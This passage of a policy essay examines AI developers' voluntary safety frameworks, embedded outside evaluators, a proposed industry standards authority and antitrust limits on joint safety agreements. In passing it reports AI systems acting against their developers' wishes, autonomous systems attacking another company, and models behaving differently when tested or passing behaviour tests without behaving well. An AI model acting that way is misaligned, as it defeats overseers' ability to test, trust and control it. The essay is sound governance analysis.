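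That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. Both sides could argue their case because the promise left unclear whether an "experimental" model used by the public counted as released. The delay helped Google commercially because it could respond to its competitors' new models without waiting for the paperwork. It also brought Google some bad publicity, most of it months later.

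### Rules that depend on rivals

Unlike a certificate authority, a company that writes its own safety framework can change a rule that becomes too burdensome and then comply with the new version. Studies that count breaches will miss such changes.

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic modeled it on the containment levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. The policy required stronger safeguards for more capable models, and Anthropic promised to pause training if it could not provide them in time. This was a serious promise because the company could lose its place among the leading developers during a pause, but only Anthropic could enforce it.

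Anthropic added an exception to the policy in the October 2024 version. It wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, because its own models would then add little to the total risk. In that case, it promised to also admit how large the overall risk was and press the American government to regulate.

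The other two leading developers added similar clauses in 2025. In February, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organisations across the field adopt similar protocols". It reasoned that society would be protected only if all the relevant developers took similar care. In April, OpenAI wrote that if a competitor "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI attached more conditions than Google DeepMind, saying it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

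There is a reasonable case for such clauses. If a careless rival has already released a model that helps people build weapons, a careful developer that holds back an equally capable one may lose its customers without making anyone much safer. This is the problem of outsiders from the first section. The clauses may also slightly deter developers from dropping their safeguards to get ahead, because the others may then drop theirs and shrink the lead.

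But the clauses also mean that one failure can spread. Suppose three developers each have a 10 per cent chance of abandoning a costly safeguard in a given year, independently of each other. The chance that at least one does so is 27 per cent (1 − 0.9³), and for six developers it is 47 per cent. Every other developer then has an excuse to follow, because each can truthfully say that it adds little to the danger, even if together they add a lot. None of the three companies named an outsider to judge whether a rival's safeguards were inadequate, so a company that wanted to relax its own rules would make that judgment itself, despite having an interest in the outcome.

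Anthropic's promise was first seriously tested in May 2025, when the company could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people with some scientific training make biological or chemical weapons. It applied the stricter safeguards its policy required in that case, including filters that block dangerous answers, before it was sure they were necessary. The safeguards cost money and sometimes annoy honest users, so this counts as keeping a promise when it was inconvenient. About a week earlier, however, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard that came with those safeguards, so that it no longer required protection against theft of the model's weights by some of the employees who worked with the systems that held them.

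The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to pause on its own. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the new policy, Anthropic argued that if careful companies stopped, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to regulate, and that one company could not manage some of the strongest security measures alone. Anthropic would still consider a delay if it was leading the race and judged the risk of catastrophe significant.

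Anthropic may well be right about the effect of one company stopping. Its argument also confirms what critics had said from the start, that a company would keep a costly voluntary promise only while it could afford to. Without a penalty that applied to every competitor, Anthropic stood to lose far more by complying than by changing the rule, which risked only embarrassment.

In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the first report's section on AI that automates AI research. It found that part of the argument did not adequately support the conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Outside review let an outsider challenge the company's reasoning and get it corrected, which the old promise to pause did not.

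Later in 2026, after AI systems had repeatedly acted against their developers' wishes, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that they had slowed reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes this as part of a wider shift among researchers and company leaders towards slower development. No competitor could have forced either company to slow down, so the companies evidently do make some sacrifices for safety. But the incidents had already made the danger hard to ignore, and either company could choose to speed up again.

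### Evaluators inside the companies

Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models or check its safety practices. Until recently, they usually saw a model shortly before release, which was often too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the most prominent incident of the year, in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development. A company may use a dangerous model internally for months before selling it, and the risk depends partly on how well the company monitors its own systems. A model may also behave better because it recognises it is being tested.

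In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others followed. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors governments place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise on 12 September. Both companies also signed an accord at the White House in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

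Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. The team's six members had company computers and desks. They could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) notes that Anthropic has no veto over what METR publishes. However, Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

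OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has a defined task. METR, for instance, is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, while Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Two of the four have described their terms in enough detail to compare with METR's at Anthropic:

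| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Internal tools and systems, close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | A handful of models, selected tests and records | Selected models and training records, and pre-approved employees |
| Publication | No company veto | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI | Employees' information needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
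| Redaction | Certain sensitive findings | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Transluce explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides whether to allow it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The two organizations plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

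OpenAI's limits on publication matter more than the short schedule. Transluce's staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they cannot publish what they find about it. Dangers that arise before release were the main reason for putting evaluators inside the companies, so the public will not see some of the evidence that Transluce is best placed to collect. The complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can delay a release. That power is the closest thing to a sanction in any of these arrangements, although the committee belongs to the foundation that controls OpenAI.

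Critics said OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee who wants to report a problem in confidence is unlikely to contact them. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise".

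OpenAI answered, reasonably for a pilot, that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot as something nobody forced OpenAI to do, but notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. The promise of employee-like access lasted about two months. OpenAI weakened it even though it could expect criticism, which suggests that bad publicity is a fairly small penalty for a company of its size.

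### What the first assessment found

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. On 5 November, METR published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had up to October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to AI.

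On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which disagreed in part with the company's latest risk report. METR accepted that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Testing the finished product could hardly have shown this, because the evidence concerned how the company works.

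Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and say whether the conclusions depended on the missing material. Apollo and Transluce have similar rights. These rights are a useful safeguard because a company cannot hide the fact that it removed damaging evidence, but they do not let an outside expert check whether METR's judgement was sound.

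*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued before the programme began that METR could not be one. It objected that some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR shares a research centre with some of them. Its main objection was that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has. The November review weakens the objection about social ties, since METR publicly criticised Anthropic on a sensitive question. The objection about authority still stands. A bank supervisor, by contrast, can order a bank to change its conduct, and the bank cannot dismiss the supervisor.

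Funding could make it harder for evaluators to stay independent as their work grows. Anthropic has also engaged the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluators. If developers choose and pay their evaluators, the evaluators will have the same conflict of interest as certificate authorities.

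Embedded evaluators raise the chance of detecting a broken safety promise, perhaps by a lot, but they do little to increase the penalty. An evaluator can publish a critical report or resign in protest, but it cannot fine a developer, stop a training run or keep a model off the market. An insurer and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed INPO's inspectors, but no insurer or regulator has a comparable role in the agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI have described. The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning may change that, depending on its powers.

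The evaluators could still help with the clauses that depend on what rivals do. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and could in principle tell each company whether the other was keeping comparable safeguards, without revealing commercial secrets. A developer would then have less excuse to relax its own rules because of a rumour. The current agreements do not appear to give METR this task, and it would need comparable access to both companies to do it well.

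Auditors would also need precise promises to check. Cotra warns that the science of auditing lags behind the discussion of it, because companies do not yet make structured claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute. For example, a company may report that its model did well on a test of good behaviour when training has merely taught the model to pass that test. METR can tell Anthropic that an argument in a risk report is weak, but it has no equivalent of the NIH containment tables for judging a training run.

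## What could an AI industry standards authority enforce?

METR and the other embedded evaluators can report that a developer has broken a safety promise, but they cannot make it keep one. On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed that the United States set up a standards body that could eventually enforce such promises. His proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, models the body on FINRA, which regulates brokers. The industry would provide most of the funding, because the body would have to hire scarce experts and buy enough computing power to test very large models. The federal government would oversee it, and its board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community.

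The body would choose benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do, and set a threshold score. Any developer whose model reached that score would count as a "Frontier Lab", regardless of its country or whether it published the model's parameters. Models below the threshold would be exempt. At first, Frontier Labs would voluntarily share each model up to 30 days before releasing it. Testers would check for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks and biology, and for signs that the model deceives people or tries to bypass its safeguards. They would revise the tests perhaps every quarter, and eventually write secret ones so that developers could not train models to pass them.

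Hassabis wrote that the process could quickly become compulsory once it had proved "effective and robust". A frontier model would then have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the Frontier Labs if the danger became serious enough. He did not explain how the body would deal with a lab that refused to slow down.

In June, Google had published a forerunner of this plan, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), with more detail about the early years, before anyone had agreed on good tests. During that period, each developer would still write its own safety rules, as it does now. It would publish them in a framework and confirm before a major release that it had followed them. Outside auditors would check this once a year and report confidentially to the body, after giving the company a chance to fix any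 problems they found.

### Who could stop a release

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted the government to have that power from the start. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to aircraft and used the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, as his example. Every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to be tested by a qualified third party for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release.

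Amodei limited this power to the four risks and asked for protection against political favouritism. He had reason to worry, since a government that can block a model for safety reasons can also block one because it dislikes the company. But his plan would let the government stop the first dangerous model, whereas Hassabis's would let a company release such a model at any time during the voluntary phase, which had no fixed end.

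Sam Altman's position is less clear. On 2 June, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules, which Khan (2026) examined provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The company wanted mandatory federal evaluations of the most capable models before release, but did not want regulators to decide whether a developer could deploy them, according to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026). Internationally, however, Altman argued in the *Financial Times* for an American-led forum similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The forum would certify countries and companies, and use access to frontier models and markets to get them to comply, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Despite OpenAI's opposition to a regulatory veto, Altman called Hassabis's plan "thoughtful", and OpenAI later joined the effort to carry it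 out.

### How the plan lost its government overseer

In June 2026, AI companies faced regulation without settled rules. An American export-control order led Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to partners the government had vetted. In *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis told Axios that the episode was "a bit of a wake-up call". He wanted the proposed watchdog running before the end of the year.

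The White House was already considering something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. In mid-July, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan, but Donald Trump had not yet seen it, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal (2026). On 3 September, the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) still described such a body as under consideration.

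By late September the plan had stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had drafted an executive order, but it did not win enough support within the administration. Trump had signed a different order at the start of June, which told agencies to develop a classified process for assessing models' hacking abilities (Axios, *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). A Chinese summary of the news, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the stall to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and says the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

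On 13 September, The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun discussing a standards body before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

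On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies now planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). As of 5 December 2026, nobody had publicly reported a launch.

According to the September reports, SAFA would do four things:

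- support tests by third parties before a developer deploys a model
- write rules on how developers report safety and security incidents
- turn the laboratories' earlier voluntary promises into specific standards of practice
- set the qualifications for independent auditors of models and laboratories

The third function could matter most. The Seoul promises, for example, did not make clear whether an "experimental" model counted as released, and a common definition of "released" would settle that.

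In late September, the working group had also not settled who could join or whether SAFA would run tests itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests some models, but some members doubted that it had enough resources. SAFA would decide which models needed assessment. 李 reports that the group did not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round, though it could cover them later if their models became capable enough. Stan wrote on 28 September that nobody had set out SAFA's enforcement powers.

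The companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June, about becoming the body's chief executive (金融界, *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局*, 2026). Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. Both know the subject well, but the body they would advise sets the qualifications for METR and its competitors and judges OpenAI's models.

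### One model that fails

Suppose SAFA exists and its members have signed a contract. A qualified tester finds that one member's new model gives real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. The member disputes the result, or thinks a competitor is about to release something just as dangerous, and puts the model on sale anyway.

Without a law behind it, SAFA could do only what the contract allows. If members had promised merely to have their models tested, releasing a model that failed would not be a breach. If they had also promised not to release a model until it passed, SAFA could respond to a breach by announcing the failure, withdrawing its approval and expelling the member. It could also claim a sum fixed in the contract, and would be more likely to collect it if each member had paid a deposit. However, American courts generally refuse to enforce a fixed sum that is far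 larger than any reasonable estimate of the harm from the breach. SAFA could also ask a court to order the member to stop selling the model, and a judge might agree, but probably not within days.

SAFA could easily detect the violation, since the release is public and it already has the test result. But the penalty could be too small to deter the developer. Suppose a month's lead over competitors is worth $500 million to the developer and the deposit is $200 million (both figures are invented). Even if the developer is certain to lose its deposit, it still comes out $300 million ahead. A deposit of more than $500 million would solve this, but few companies would agree to it, and one that expected a penalty might resign from SAFA before the release.

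If banks, insurers and hospitals bought only models that had passed, a developer whose model failed might lose far more than its deposit. The other members could also refuse to do business with the offender, which would hurt if one of them supplied its computing power. But competitors who agreed to do this could be breaking antitrust law.

A statute would change most of this. Morgan (2026), of the Washington Legal Foundation, opposes an AI version of FINRA, but in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* he quotes a supporter describing how one would work. Membership would be mandatory, and the body would enforce its own rules, which would have the force of law. Members could appeal its enforcement decisions to a supervising government agency and then to a federal court. Cato Institute (2026) sketches a similar arrangement, in which accredited evaluators would also keep monitoring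 models after release.

In the same case, the developer could no longer resign and stay in business, and selling a model that had failed would be illegal. The authority could fine the developer and order it to withdraw the model. The order matters more because it takes away most of the gain from the breach, which a fine leaves in place. If the authority got the model off the market after three days, the developer would have had only about a tenth of its month's lead. That tenth would be worth $50 million, so any larger fine would make the breach unprofitable.

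This works only if the ban takes effect at once, but a developer would probably insist on a government review first, as Alpine Securities did when FINRA tried to expel it. A statute would therefore need to keep a failed model off the market during the review. Even that would not help with an open-weight model once people had downloaded it, so the authority would have to act before such a model was released.

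Morgan thinks the whole arrangement is unconstitutional. The Constitution requires that officials with real executive power be appointed in specified ways, often with the Senate's consent, and nobody at FINRA has been. His foundation has made this argument in a court case about FINRA. FINRA still operates, so for now the argument poses a legal risk but hasn't settled the question. Congress could reduce that risk by letting the private body run the tests and recommend a decision, while a government official made the final one. That would be slower, and closer to what Amodei proposed.

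SAFA could also have informal government backing, which falls between contract and statute. The government showed in June that it could restrict a model without any standards body, and a failed test that SAFA made public might prompt it to do so again. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed the nuclear industry's inspectors in this way, but it had clear legal powers over every reactor. A developer deciding whether to ignore SAFA would have to guess what the White House would do. The administration intervened twice in the summer, but by mid-September Trump was dismissing warnings about AI as "hoaxes".

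### Money, rivals and foreigners

Critics of the Hassabis plan first objected to its industry funding. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) compare this funding to that of the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies whose debt they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Two of the three once held senior AI posts in the US government, and the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, published their article, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

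Hassabis replies that only the industry can pay for the people and computers the work needs. He told Axios that most of the board should be independent. That would help, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that FINRA already requires public members to outnumber industry ones, and that people still worry about conflicts of interest among the public members.

SAFA would depend more on each member than FINRA does. FINRA has thousands of fee-paying members that cannot easily leave, so it can displease any one of them without risking much of its budget. If three companies shared SAFA's costs equally, one resignation would remove a third of its budget, and staff might soften their report of a failed test to avoid that.

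Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian competitor Cohere, accused the big American laboratories on 13 September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times reports that he agreed AI needs rules but objected to who would write them. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, which would be much harder for start-ups and open-source developers.

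Hassabis's answer was to exempt everyone below the frontier and give open-source developers a voice on the board. That works for most start-ups, but less well for a developer just below the threshold, since its largest competitors would help decide where the threshold goes. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also strip out its safeguards, so it might never be able to pass a test that a hosted model of the same ability passes because of its filters. That may be the right result if the ability is dangerous enough, but a body run by three companies that mostly sell access to hosted models is poorly suited to decide.

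The working group expected to leave Meta and the open-source developers out of the first round. This answers the objection that SAFA would burden them, but it also leaves several capable developers outside the rules. A dangerous release by one of them could trigger the clauses that let members relax their own safeguards.

A subtler kind of capture is influence over which harms get regulated. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI governance plan draws the boundaries of what counts as harm* argues that by proposing a special regulator for national security dangers and leaving most other problems to existing law, Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. Google replies in its June paper that chatbots and other everyday uses raise different risks, which Congress and existing agencies can deal with separately. There is a good case for separating them, since experts on biological weapons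 have no special knowledge of copyright or child safety. But this approach depends on Congress passing laws for the other risks, which get less attention until it does.

Nguyen and colleagues expect governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an American body funded by American companies as the legitimate judge of international standards. Google hoped for agreements under which other countries would accept the body's approval automatically. Kahn (2026) points out in *A FINRA for AI?* that even without such agreements, a test required for the American market would cover any foreign developer that wanted American users, and that many countries already rely on the US Food and Drug Administration's decisions about drugs. But a country that built a model only for its army would not care about the American market. Kahn's argument also assumes that the law requires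 the test, and without that requirement SAFA would have no power over a Chinese developer that chose not to join.

### Access and the missing timetable

An evaluator can test only what a company lets it see. Nguyen and colleagues observe that companies now grant access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. Hassabis's proposed 30 days would be an improvement, but he wrote "up to" 30 days, which sets a maximum and no minimum. A company could hand over its model two days before launch and still comply. The period also starts too late to catch dangers that arise during internal use.

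The CFR proposal's remedy is to put money and access in the same agreement. Each company would commit to providing both for several years, including access to its undeployed internal systems, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. A company could still break the agreement, but it would have to do so openly.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now leads research at the safety non-profit LawZero, accepted that a voluntary start was practical. But he told Kahn that there had to be "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory rules, and he wanted independent auditors to check whether companies met the standards. Hassabis had said only that formal rules could follow quickly once the tests had been shown to work. One reason to wait is that the science of testing AI is immature, and a bad test would do more damage as a legal requirement than as an experiment. But Hassabis did not say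 who would decide that the tests were good enough. If the companies have a say, those that expect to fail have good reason to keep finding faults in the tests.

Congress could meet both concerns by fixing a date on which testing becomes mandatory and letting the body keep revising the tests after that. SAFA's members could agree to bind each other to the rules from a certain date, but only a government can bind non-members, and in September the companies were planning to start without one. That makes Bengio's demand harder for SAFA to meet than it was in July.

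### Three jobs for three institutions

Nguyen and colleagues think most of these problems come from giving one institution too much to do. They would split the work into three parts, with separate organisations and funding for each.

The first part of the proposal is writing the standards, which includes defining "safe" and "tested". AI companies should not fund this work. The second is building shared testing tools, so that results from different evaluators are comparable. AI companies could contribute money and engineers to this part, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that already runs AI benchmarks. The third is the evaluation itself, which would go to institutions with a record of working in the public interest. The suggested pair is RAND, a research organisation with long experience of classified work, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit that defends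 civil rights. They would coordinate existing evaluators in universities, governments and non-profits.

The proposal also covers secrecy. A body that sees every frontier model before release would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and some of its findings would be dangerous. It would publish simple ratings, give detailed findings only to the laboratory concerned, and classify the details of dangerous capabilities. A small group with security clearance would tell the evaluators about current threats but would not write the tests. If SAFA ran its own tests without the government, it would need a similar arrangement, which would be much harder to set up.

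One proposal is to certify a company's procedures and its continuous monitoring rather than a single model on a single day, because models change every few weeks. That is sensible, but Responsible Care also certified procedures, with little measurable effect. Certification would have to depend on what the monitoring finds, not just on whether a company does it.

The split handles the conflict of interest over funding well, because a company that pays for testing tools has little influence over what counts as a pass and cannot cut off funding to the people who decide. But it leaves open where the neutral money would come from. This is a serious gap, since the obvious source is a government that has so far been reluctant to act. The design also includes little detail on what happens after a failure. In the case above, the developer would find the failed test much harder to dispute, but a month's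 lead would still be worth $500 million, compared with a deposit of $200 million.

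## Does antitrust law let rival AI developers bind each other?

If SAFA's members all refused to supply a developer that had released a failed model, the developer could sue them under antitrust law. The law bans many agreements between competitors because companies have long used such agreements to keep prices high.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would cover most business contracts, since a factory that promises its output to one customer can't sell it to another. Courts therefore strike down only unreasonable restraints, which they identify in two main ways.

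Some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or produce less, are automatically illegal (*illegal per se*), whatever the competitors' reasons. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition, for instance by reducing choice. The defendants can then show that it also helps competition, and the plaintiff can answer that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit. Plaintiffs lose most of these cases, so the court's choice of test matters a lot.

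A friendly administration gives developers only limited protection from antitrust cases. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce the law, but customers and competitors can also sue for three times their losses. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) adds that state attorneys general can bring cases whatever the federal agencies decide.

### Safety as a defence

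The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete for jobs on price. It argued that engineers who had to underbid each other would do worse work and endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true. It called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had chosen competition and only Congress could make exceptions.

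AI developers who wanted to slow down together would have to make a very similar argument, that competition makes their product dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to them, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, so the two cases differ mostly in scale.

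The decision leaves developers a narrower argument, that a common safety test can help competition. A hospital that cannot judge a model itself may be more willing to buy one that has passed the test, which could increase sales and help good products compete. A court can weigh that benefit because it concerns competition. The argument is much weaker for a pause, because a pause gives the hospital nothing new to buy.

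### Writing and enforcing the rule

Two later cases concern companies that used a safety standard against a competitor. In the first, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a widely adopted code for boilers. An executive at the leading maker of a boiler safety device sat on the committee that interpreted it. When a smaller firm, Hydrolevel, brought out a rival device, he helped arrange an official letter that cast doubt on its safety, and his company's salesmen used the letter to discourage customers from buying it. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society itself liable, although it had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it. By the same reasoning, SAFA might have to pay if an expert on loan from one member unfairly failed another company's model, even if SAFA's board did not know.

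In the second case, *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a national safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, where plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel makers argued that this amounted to lobbying governments, which the law protects, because many states adopted the code as law. The court disagreed because the association was a private body and some of its voters had a financial interest in the result. If SAFA's founders wrote a test that open-weight models could not pass, they could not defend it merely by saying they hoped Congress would adopt it.

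In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to disconnect their private lines to Harold Silver, a Texas securities dealer who was not a member, and refused to tell him why. A joint refusal to deal like this was normally illegal *per se*, but the exchange argued that federal securities law required it to police its members. The court accepted that the law protected some private discipline, but only as much as the regulatory system needed, which did not include withholding the exchange's reasons from Silver. An AI authority created by statute could therefore punish a developer with less antitrust risk than SAFA could, provided it told the developer the charge and gave it a hearing.

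Without a statute, a consortium can still expel a member. In 1985 the Supreme Court ruled that expulsion from a stationers' buying cooperative was not automatically illegal unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something firms needed to compete. This is a problem for enforcing safety rules, because expulsion is most likely to be lawful when it does little harm to the expelled firm. Cutting a developer off from computing power would be a far stronger deterrent but much harder to defend in court.

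### Four agreements, from safest to riskiest

Felstead's article deals mainly with pauses. Together with the cases above and Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, it supports a rough ranking:

| Agreement between developers | Likely legal test | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share information about threats | Rule of reason | Low |
| Use common safety tests | Rule of reason | Fairly low if outsiders run the tests |
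| Hold back any model that fails | Unclear | Substantial |
| Pause training together | Possibly illegal *per se* | High |

Sharing a jailbreak does not stop any developer from selling its products, but developers may reveal commercial secrets, such as the date of their next release, along with the safety information. A neutral body can reduce this risk by removing such details before it passes a report on. Congress set a precedent in 2015 by giving companies an antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats.

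Common tests carry somewhat more risk, because a biased test can hurt a competitor. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, but neither had to act on the results. A 2004 law guarantees that courts will judge standards bodies under the rule of reason, and limits damages to the actual loss if those bodies notify the government. But it covers only bodies with open and balanced procedures, and does not protect the companies that take part. Testing also does not entitle companies to discuss prices. Felstead points out that two developers that agreed on a minimum price for their safest models would risk automatic condemnation, even if they meant to spend the money on safety research.

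An agreement to hold back models that fail safety tests limits what companies sell, so a court could treat it as a restriction on output. The legal risk depends largely on whether one developer's failure also stops other developers' models. Felstead discusses a scheme by Alaga and Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops work on it, and the other developers, once notified, stop work on similar models. All of them resume when the models meet set safety thresholds. The scheme is easier to defend if each developer signs separately with the same outside auditor instead of directly with the others, but one company's failure still keeps another company's product off the market. A rule that stopped only the failed model, and let its developer fix it and try again, would look more like ordinary product certification.

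Courts sometimes accept limits on output when a product could not exist without them. In a 1984 case about televised college football, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason because teams have to agree on rules before they can play each other, but it still struck down the limits on broadcasts. This reasoning does not help AI developers much, since they can make models without agreeing on anything.

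A joint pause in training carries the most antitrust risk because, on its face, it is an agreement among competitors to stop developing products. Felstead observes that the features that would make it work, such as firm commitments, verification and consequences for anyone who defects, would also prove to a court that an agreement existed. A company may lawfully pause alone, but competitive pressure makes that unlikely. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all developers to stop training the most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused.

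In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful rival that comes close to building AI more capable than people at most valuable work. OpenAI can decide on its own to stop competing, but it can hardly assist a rival that hasn't agreed to the help, and that agreement could violate antitrust law.

An illegal pause would also be a poor way to bind anyone. Courts do not enforce a promise that is itself an unlawful restraint, so the other members could not collect the defector's deposit. The Justice Department offers leniency to the first member who reports a criminal conspiracy, so a developer that wanted to leave might report its partners.

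The first section's inequality can include the legal risk. Let *q* be the chance that a developer loses an antitrust case because it kept to the pause, and *D* what it would then pay. It complies only if

*pL* > *G* + *qD*

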